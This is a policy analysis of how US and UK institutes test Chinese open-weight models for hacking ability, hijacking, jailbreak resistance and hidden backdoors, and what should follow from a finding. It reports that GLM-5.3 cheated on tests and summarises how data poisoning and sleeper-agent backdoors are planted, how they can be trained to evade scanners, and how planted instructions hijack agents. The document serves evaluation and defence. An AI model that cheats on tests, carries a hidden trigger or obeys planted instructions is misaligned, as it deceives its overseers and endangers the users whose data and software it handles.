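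Officials who want a stricter test for some foreign models could avoid much of this argument by basing the test on the reason for suspicion. For instance, a rule could require a search for hidden behaviour whenever the law in a developer's home country lets the state demand the developer's secret help. The rule would still cover Chinese developers, but it might also cover some from friendly countries with broad surveillance laws, and the government would have to decide whether to apply it to them too.

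## Testing a foreign model without its developer's help

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study China's frontier models and publish the results. In 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) and GLM-5.3. How much the United States loses by leaving Chinese models out of its pre-release review depends largely on how much CAISI can learn from these tests, and how soon.

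### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, which kept the test questions away from Z.ai. CAISI warned that tests run through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI used a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and let the model reason for as long as they allow.

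A mistake in running a model, such as cutting off its answers too early, can make it look much weaker than it is. Testers working alone have no engineer from the developer to point it out. CAISI therefore repeated two tests whose scores Z.ai had published, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and got matching scores. The match made a serious set-up error unlikely and suggested that the compression had done little harm.

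Small details of the test setup can still affect results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used an instruction published by Z.ai to give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score. Test scores were 5–10% lower without this instruction.

The most important test of hacking ability was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on this and other tests.

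| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 95.5% |
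| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on science questions and competition mathematics. All the models CAISI compared scored above 90% on these tests, so there was little room for them to differ. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2's score was less than 40% of Mythos Preview's.

PortBench is useful for checking a developer's claims because CAISI keeps the questions secret, which makes it hard to train a model on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

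To test for agent hijacking, CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an assistant in a simulated office and planted an attacker's instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI also used software that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, including Chinese ones, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is fairly uncertain. Still, GLM-5.2's results suggest that obedience to planted instructions, which Remler had listed among the problems of Chinese models, varies a good deal from one Chinese model to another.

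GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without any stated criminal purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work could be used for.

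GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether each answer complied with the request and how detailed it was, but not whether it was correct. The results therefore provide little evidence of how useful the model would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

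### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

CAISI and UK AISI worked faster on Kimi K3, publishing their assessment on 23 July, seven days after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.2 for 22 days before CAISI finished testing it.

The main test was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, and the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

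Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder, it scored 32.2%, while the American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The American models did so in an average of 20.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had built in. But one success in ten could be enough for a criminal with many possible targets.

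Working this quickly left the institutes with less evidence. The hosting limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. Even so, they took a week to produce a preliminary report on hacking, while Remler wanted a broader report within 72 hours.

The early test gave officials results, including the failure of Kimi K3's safeguards, before the weights spread. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. There is no public sign that the assessment changed Moonshot's plans.

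### What testers found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview in CAISI's July report. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and warned that it was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported. CAISI published its assessment 34 days later, on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. By late September, a tester had found GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

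The comparison with Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement.

Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超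 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai's own figures show that GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Baptista and Chen wrote in a Reuters report that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 84.5% and Mythos 5 at 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

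Open weights allowed an American government body, a competitor, a private firm and a Japanese institute to each examine GLM-5.3 within 11 weeks of the announcement, without needing Z.ai's permission. Outsiders who want to test a closed American model with its filters off need its developer's help. So a Chinese open-weight model may get less government testing before release than a closed American one, but more independent testing afterwards.

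### What can make the results misleading

Testers can underestimate a model if they put too little effort into drawing out its abilities. UK AISI said it probably underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly, because it did not look for adjustments to its set-up that suited those models. An American developer can help testers draw out a model's abilities, as OpenAI's experts did during CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6. For a Chinese model, testers may have only the developer's published instructions. A criminal group with the weights, however, could spend months improving its own set-up or training the model further.

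Refusals can also lower a score. CAISI left every model's built-in safeguards in place during its ability tests, including GLM-5.2's. The safeguards probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's results on ExploitBench, since it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

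Compression is a smaller worry. CAISI checked its set-up using science and mathematics questions with short answers. A slight loss of precision might matter more in an attack that takes hundreds of steps, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. It still makes sense to test the compressed version that Z.ai serves, because many people use it, but an attacker with enough hardware could run the uncompressed one.

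Many of the test sets are small. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Similarly, a model that refuses one exploit task in ten would still refuse none of ten tasks about a third of the time. The average of 17 steps is more informative than the success rate because every attempt contributes to it. ExploitBench is also narrow, since all 41 flaws it includes are in one piece of browser software.

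When CAISI measured ability, it tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off. This was the right way to find out which country's models are more capable, but criminals don't get those versions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 scored far lower on ExploitBench, but an attacker could use all of its ability. The gap in scores therefore overstates how much safer it is for the public to have the Chinese model.

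Scores from different reports are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint report published six days later. CAISI gave the first figure a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second was about as precise, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty, so the testers probably changed the setup. The joint report does not explain the difference. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points in the joint report, but the lead would be 10.8 points if the GLM-5.2 score came from the earlier one.

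Developers' scores can differ even more. According to Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran ExploitBench three times and credited the model with every milestone it reached in any of the runs. If a model reaches a milestone in only one of the three runs, this method gives it full credit, while averaging the runs would give it a third. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is therefore not good evidence that it nearly equals Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's test.

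Some errors make a model look better than it is. Its developer may have trained it on the questions of a public test, deliberately or by accident, or the model may cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model cheated in Irregular's tests. Z.ai had restricted which websites the model could reach during ExploitBench to prevent cheating. Cheating lowers confidence in the measured skill, and it is also worrying in itself, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore a user's instructions too.

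All of these problems can also arise with American models, which can cheat or have abilities that testers fail to draw out. The main disadvantage of testing a foreign model is that its developer doesn't help find the errors. CAISI's tests of ability and safeguards also cannot rule out a backdoor, because finding one requires a different kind of search.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI's estimate of the American lead combines many tests into one number. The method comes from school examinations, where examiners work out from a table of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

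p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the chance of success is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about one time in 15.

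CAISI converted these results into a lag by finding an earlier American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that were not public. A different reasonable set of tests would still give a somewhat different lag.

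UK AISI measured the lag only on hacking. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, along with simulated network attacks such as "The Last Ones". The table compares its results with those of other testers. The CAISI lags for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged similar.

| Chinese model | Tester | What the tester measured | Lag behind leading American models |
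|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
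| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Anthropic | Building complete attacks | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not include a lag in months.

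UK AISI's results suggest that Chinese models catch up sooner on separate skills than on long attacks that combine them. The institute considered its evidence on long attacks weaker because it had fewer of them to test with, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference between separate skills and long attacks matters for defenders because a model with good separate skills mainly helps people who already know how to run an attack, while one that can finish a long attack could replace some of that expertise.

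Open-weight models' lag in hacking seems to have shortened. In UK AISI's internal tests, those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, while the two it tested in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data that put the general gap at 4 to 8 months, and Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 is close to the old range. There is good evidence for a lead of several months, but weaker evidence that it is steadily shrinking.

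Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help a lot if a model occasionally succeeds, but are little use if it always gets stuck at the same step.

These measurements suggest that officials would get some months of warning about hacking ability, which supports part of the argument for testing American models first. Defenders made some use of the time before GLM-5.3's release. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though the benefit depends on how many software makers and users had fixed by then.

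## Checking for hidden or state-directed behaviour

Testers know what to look for when they measure a model's hacking ability, but a backdoor may be designed to stay hidden until a particular word, user or date appears. The risk of a backdoor is the best reason to give some foreign models extra tests, because a hostile government could have both a motive to plant one and the power to make a developer help.

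### How a backdoor gets into a model

A developer can create a backdoor by mixing a few examples of it into the training data. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on a large number of sound programs, plus a few hundred examples in which the request mentions a certain power company and the answer contains a flawed login page. The model learns both patterns, so other customers get sound code, and so does a tester who never mentions the power company.

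An outsider can try the same thing by planting blog posts, forum threads or social media posts that look legitimate and waiting for a developer to collect them from the web, as Staheli (2026) described to the congressional commission on China.

An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model with surprisingly little training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reports tests on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise. With 100 documents,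 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a developer cannot count on a bigger dataset to dilute the poison.

The team got similar results from fine-tuning, this time with a trigger that made a model obey harmful requests. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

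These experiments do not show that an outsider can sabotage a finished product by posting text online. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably easier than teaching it to put a subtle flaw in a working program. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and more training on clean data weakened one of them.

A developer can plant hidden behaviour much more easily because it controls every stage of training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, especially in the largest models.

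### How well detection works

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because nobody happens to use the trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion phrases. A trigger may also be a topic or a kind of user. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research from odd-looking trigger words, which a filter might detect, to natural phrases that blend in with normal requests.

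A tester who has a model's weights can search for a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples. It has the model produce a lot of text, looks for recurring fragments, and checks whether any of them change the model's behaviour as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of six models that researchers had trained to write insecure code.

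That is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many.

The scanner's approach also suits fixed phrases better than triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 pieces of text sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

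Other methods look inside the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by examining the weights without running the model. Both types of model tested had fewer than 400 million parameters. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, all eight still carried traces of the trigger, but the method no longer identified it.

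Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), this method separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers knew the triggers. In another experiment, simple detectors that did not require knowing the trigger ranked prompts that set off a backdoor above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. A company could use such a detector to flag these prompts during daily operation, even if nobody had found the trigger. But researchers built the backdoors in these experiments, and a hostile developer might train its model to evade such detectors.

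Testers who can only ask a model questions are the least able to detect hidden behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors often missed a model's hidden loyalty even when they knew whom it favoured, and models without one also gave answers that looked loyal.

How much a clean scan should reassure officials therefore depends on who might have planted the backdoor. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model contains one. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors, as Microsoft's did, and raises few false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.6%. But a developer who had trained the model to evade the scanner might reduce the catch rate to 10%, and a clean scan would then lower the chance only to about 4.5%.

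### What testers have found in Chinese models

The published evidence on Chinese models mostly concerns weaknesses and censorship. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When given a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

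Weak security is the most likely explanation. A deliberate backdoor would serve whoever built it, whereas anyone, including China's enemies, can exploit an agent that obeys planted instructions. NIST treats hijacking as a risk for AI agents in general, and CAISI later found GLM-5.2 more resistant to it than other Chinese open-weight models. Whatever the cause, users have good reason to avoid a model that is easily hijacked.

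CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%.

The difference between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model that CAISI tested in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If Moonshot had wanted to persuade foreigners, it would presumably have focused on English. The pattern is consistent with Moonshot following China's content rules or training the model on censored Chinese websites. Following those rules would be state-directed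 behaviour, but the rules are published. The behaviour still affects people abroad who use the model in Chinese.

Political training may have a less obvious effect on computer code. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase describing the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". Each task had 121 variations, each tried five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts for every model in the study. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any such phrase and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system in Tibet. The 19% rate is fairly normal, since Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model.

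The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the increase is about 20 more flawed programs. With 121 variations, one or two increases of that size could easily occur by chance. CrowdStrike's more convincing finding is that the code was significantly worse for several politically sensitive groups, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. An AI model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

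CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Some details support this. In one example, the code for a Tibetan customer was not valid, whereas a saboteur would want a program that worked and hid its flaw. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

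More worryingly, a model might write worse code for the American government. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested this in May 2026 with four Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows changes in flaws from Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) and refusal rates from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

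| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the user is a US government agency | Refusals of US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Only Qwen3-Coder's result is large. All four Chinese developers are subject to the same laws, so a general order from Beijing would not explain why Kimi's code stayed the same and was the most secure of all. An order to Alibaba alone could explain Qwen's result, but so could an accident in its training. Booz Allen found no backdoors and had no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

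The study has other weaknesses. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for flaws, and it spread the runs over many tasks, users and phrases. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* also reports that the Chinese models refused the China-related tasks "in all cases" while accepting the same tasks about Russia. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8% refusal rate. The firm sells AI evaluation services and wants the government to block Chinese models by default. Still, replacing China with Russia in a task is a good way to distinguish political censorship from a general reluctance to do military work.

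In Finding 5 of their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the finding cites research, similar to CrowdStrike's, on models writing insecure code after political prompts. It also cites evidence that Zhipu's newest model can build complete exploits and that spending about $4,400 to weaken its safeguards cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Only the research on insecure code concerns hidden behaviour, and political training could have caused that behaviour without any plan to sabotage the code. The other evidence would be just as alarming if the model came from an American company such as Nvidia. The report also has a classified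 annex, which may contain more evidence.

Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a released Chinese model. Some reports of backdoors concern code outside the weights. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* mentions an apparently hidden backdoor linked to servers controlled by the Chinese government, but researchers found that code in DeepSeek's website. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Most such warnings concern unsafe code packaged with a model, which scanning software can find, and they are not specific to Chinese developers.

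The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, since current methods could easily miss a well-made backdoor. Still, it means officials who want extra tests for Chinese models should present them as a precaution.

### What changes when users run the model themselves

China's intelligence law matters most to people who use a Chinese developer's own service. DeepSeek stores its users' prompts and personal details on servers in China, where the authorities can demand them. According to CyberScoop, a 2025 report by the House select committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Running the model's weights outside the developer's service changes who can see the data and who can alter the model.

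| Where the model runs | Who can see the user's data | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's service | The developer, and the Chinese authorities through it | The developer, at any time and even for a single customer |
| An American cloud company's service | The cloud company, which answers to American courts | The cloud company |
| The user's own servers | The user | The user |

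A backdoor in the weights would work in all three places. Weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, but companies increasingly give models tools that can. For example, a hospital might run a Chinese model on its own machines and let it read and answer email. An attacker who knew the trigger could email it to the model, which might then attach a list of patients to its reply. The hospital could prevent much of this by letting the software send data only to approved addresses. That precaution would also help against hijacking, which can have the same result without a backdoor. It would not help a company whose model had inserted a hidden flaw into software the company then sold.

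Chinese law affects developer-hosted and self-hosted models at different times. Besides their duties under the intelligence law, Chinese firms must give "technical support and assistance" to the public security authorities on request, as the House Homeland Security Committee noted in an April letter to Airbnb. Officials could use such powers to demand a customer's prompts from DeepSeek at any time. But they could affect a copy that an American hospital has already downloaded only if they acted before its release or the hospital installed a new version. A self-hosting company can therefore keep relying on a test of the files it has, but each new version needs its own test.

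These laws show that Beijing could ask a developer for a backdoor and that the developer would find it hard to refuse, but they are not evidence that Beijing has asked. A developer would have commercial reasons to resist, since a single proven backdoor could ruin its business abroad.

### Why domestic models need the check too

Poisoned text on the web can end up in any company's training data, so a review that searched only Chinese models would miss a backdoor that a Chinese intelligence officer had planted in an American one. Employees could also tamper with the training of an American model.

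American companies have also released software with undisclosed behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. The change was crude, and users noticed it within hours. A change that appeared only for certain users might have lasted much longer.

Governments have also weakened domestic products. In 2006 NIST, now CAISI's parent body, published a standard that included the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Experts soon suspected that it contained an NSA backdoor. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the American company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its security products, and NIST dropped it in 2014. This history gives European and Chinese officials a reason to check American models for hidden behaviour.

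A model's nationality can also be hard to identify. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot AI model, and Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. A test based on where the seller is located would treat Cursor's model as American, even though it could have inherited anything hidden in Moonshot's weights.

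There is still a good argument for searching some foreign models more thoroughly for hidden behaviour. An outsider who poisons a website cannot choose the rest of the training data or check whether the attack worked. A developer acting for a hostile state could do both, and could keep training the model until every published scanner missed the backdoor. American officials also have a better chance of getting training records and interviews from OpenAI than from Moonshot, so with Moonshot they have to rely more on examining the model itself. Both reasons depend more on the developer's situation than on its nationality, and they apply less to Mistral than to Alibaba.

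### A common check with added depth

A basic check could apply to every model above a set ability level, and to any model that a government or hospital plans to use for sensitive work. The developer or seller would name the base model and say who trained it further and where the fine-tuning data came from. Testers would scan the model's files for unsafe code, run available trigger scanners if they had the weights, and measure how well the model resists hijacking.

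Testers would also give the model the same tasks on behalf of different users, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen did, and swap the countries. For example, an American model should write equally good code for an agency in Washington and one in Beijing, or its maker should be able to explain why it doesn't. These comparisons need many repetitions. Testers would need about 400 answers for each kind of user to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27%. According to Booz Allen, most companies run each prompt once when they decide whether to accept a model.

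Testers would search a model more thoroughly for hidden behaviour if a hostile state could secretly compel its developer, or if the developer could not or would not document the model's training. They would try triggers that a hostile state might choose, including the names of defence contractors, power companies and dissident groups, in several languages. They would examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, and repeat these checks for each new version.

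Officials should also measure how good their search is. One team could plant ten backdoors in copies of the model, some of them designed to evade the known scanners, and a second team could look for them without knowing the triggers. If the second team found only three, officials would know not to put much trust in a clean result on the original model. Retraining a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro is expensive, so the teams might have to practise on a smaller model from the same developer.

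This kind of search works best on open weights. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, testers depend on Alibaba's service, and Alibaba could serve a different version of the model to any account it recognised as a tester's. A closed model from a hostile state is therefore the hardest kind to check for hidden behaviour.

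## Choosing what should follow from a finding

Once Alibaba has published a model's weights, an American test can no longer delay the release or get existing copies repaired. The test is then useful only if it changes the behavior of others, such as the companies that build products on the model, the hosts that run it, and the hospitals and agencies that buy the products.

An invented example helps compare the options. A software supplier in Ohio downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, trains it further on medical letters and sells the result to hospitals as WardNote. The product reads referral letters, drafts replies and emails them. Its customers are a private hospital, a state university hospital, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital and a military hospital. CAISI then finds that the Qwen model is easy to hijack, so a forged referral letter might make WardNote email other patients'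 records to a stranger.

Many of the American proposals for such cases are among the 12 recommendations in the House committees' report of 20 November. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), these include testing Chinese models systematically, setting a standard for recording where models come from, and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees' Republican chairmen issued the report, and it has no legal force. Several bills would do some of the same things, but any not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

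### Publishing a warning

The mildest measure is to tell people what the testers found. In *Red Lines*, Remler proposes that the Commerce Department do this routinely, publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Writing in June, he counted only three published assessments of Chinese models, all of which came out weeks or months after the models' release, and after the technical work was complete.

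CAISI has sometimes been faster since then, but even its quicker report on Kimi K3 took a week. It also waited nine days to publish its finished report on GLM-5.2, while Remler would allow three days for the whole job.

In three days, testers can run a standard set of hijacking attacks, jailbreaks and political questions on a model they can download on the first day, but they don't have time to search seriously for hidden behaviour or run repeated trials of long attacks. A 72-hour report should therefore be provisional, with a fuller one to follow. The deadline should also cover American open-weight models. Nvidia's don't go through the August review either, and a hospital that downloads one needs the information just as soon.

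Remler also wants CISA to issue alerts about Chinese models and to set up a centre where companies share reports of AI threats. An alert could include instructions for users, such as how to stop a model from emailing unapproved addresses. He also proposes a classified programme at the Energy Department to attack Chinese models as an adversary would, but hospitals would benefit only if officials released some of the results.

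A bill before Congress would also have the government publicise risks, but only those of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that the bill would also promote American open models. Readers have a reason to doubt a government's safety warnings about some models when it is promoting their competitors.

Warnings mainly protect a model's users. Software makers can also learn from them how good freely available hacking tools have become, but criminals can still use those tools. Nobody has to act on a warning, and some people who should won't know it concerns them. The four hospitals bought WardNote and may not realise that an alert about Qwen, the model it is built on, affects them. The supplier will recognise the name, but it would have to repeat the test on WardNote to see whether the finding applies, because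 its own training may have made the model easier or harder to hijack.

### Disclosing the base model

The House committees recommend a model provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which would help with the problem of names. Software companies already produce bills of materials, which list a product's components, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects something they own. WardNote's list would give the exact version of Qwen, the company that trained it further, the source of the training data and the place where the model runs. When CAISI published its finding, each hospital could search its lists for that version.

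Disclosure would work equally well for a flaw in an Nvidia model, so the duty to disclose doesn't need to depend on a model's origin. Customers can still consider origin when they decide what to do with the information. A military hospital might reject any Chinese base model, while a private clinic might only ask for the results of a hijacking test.

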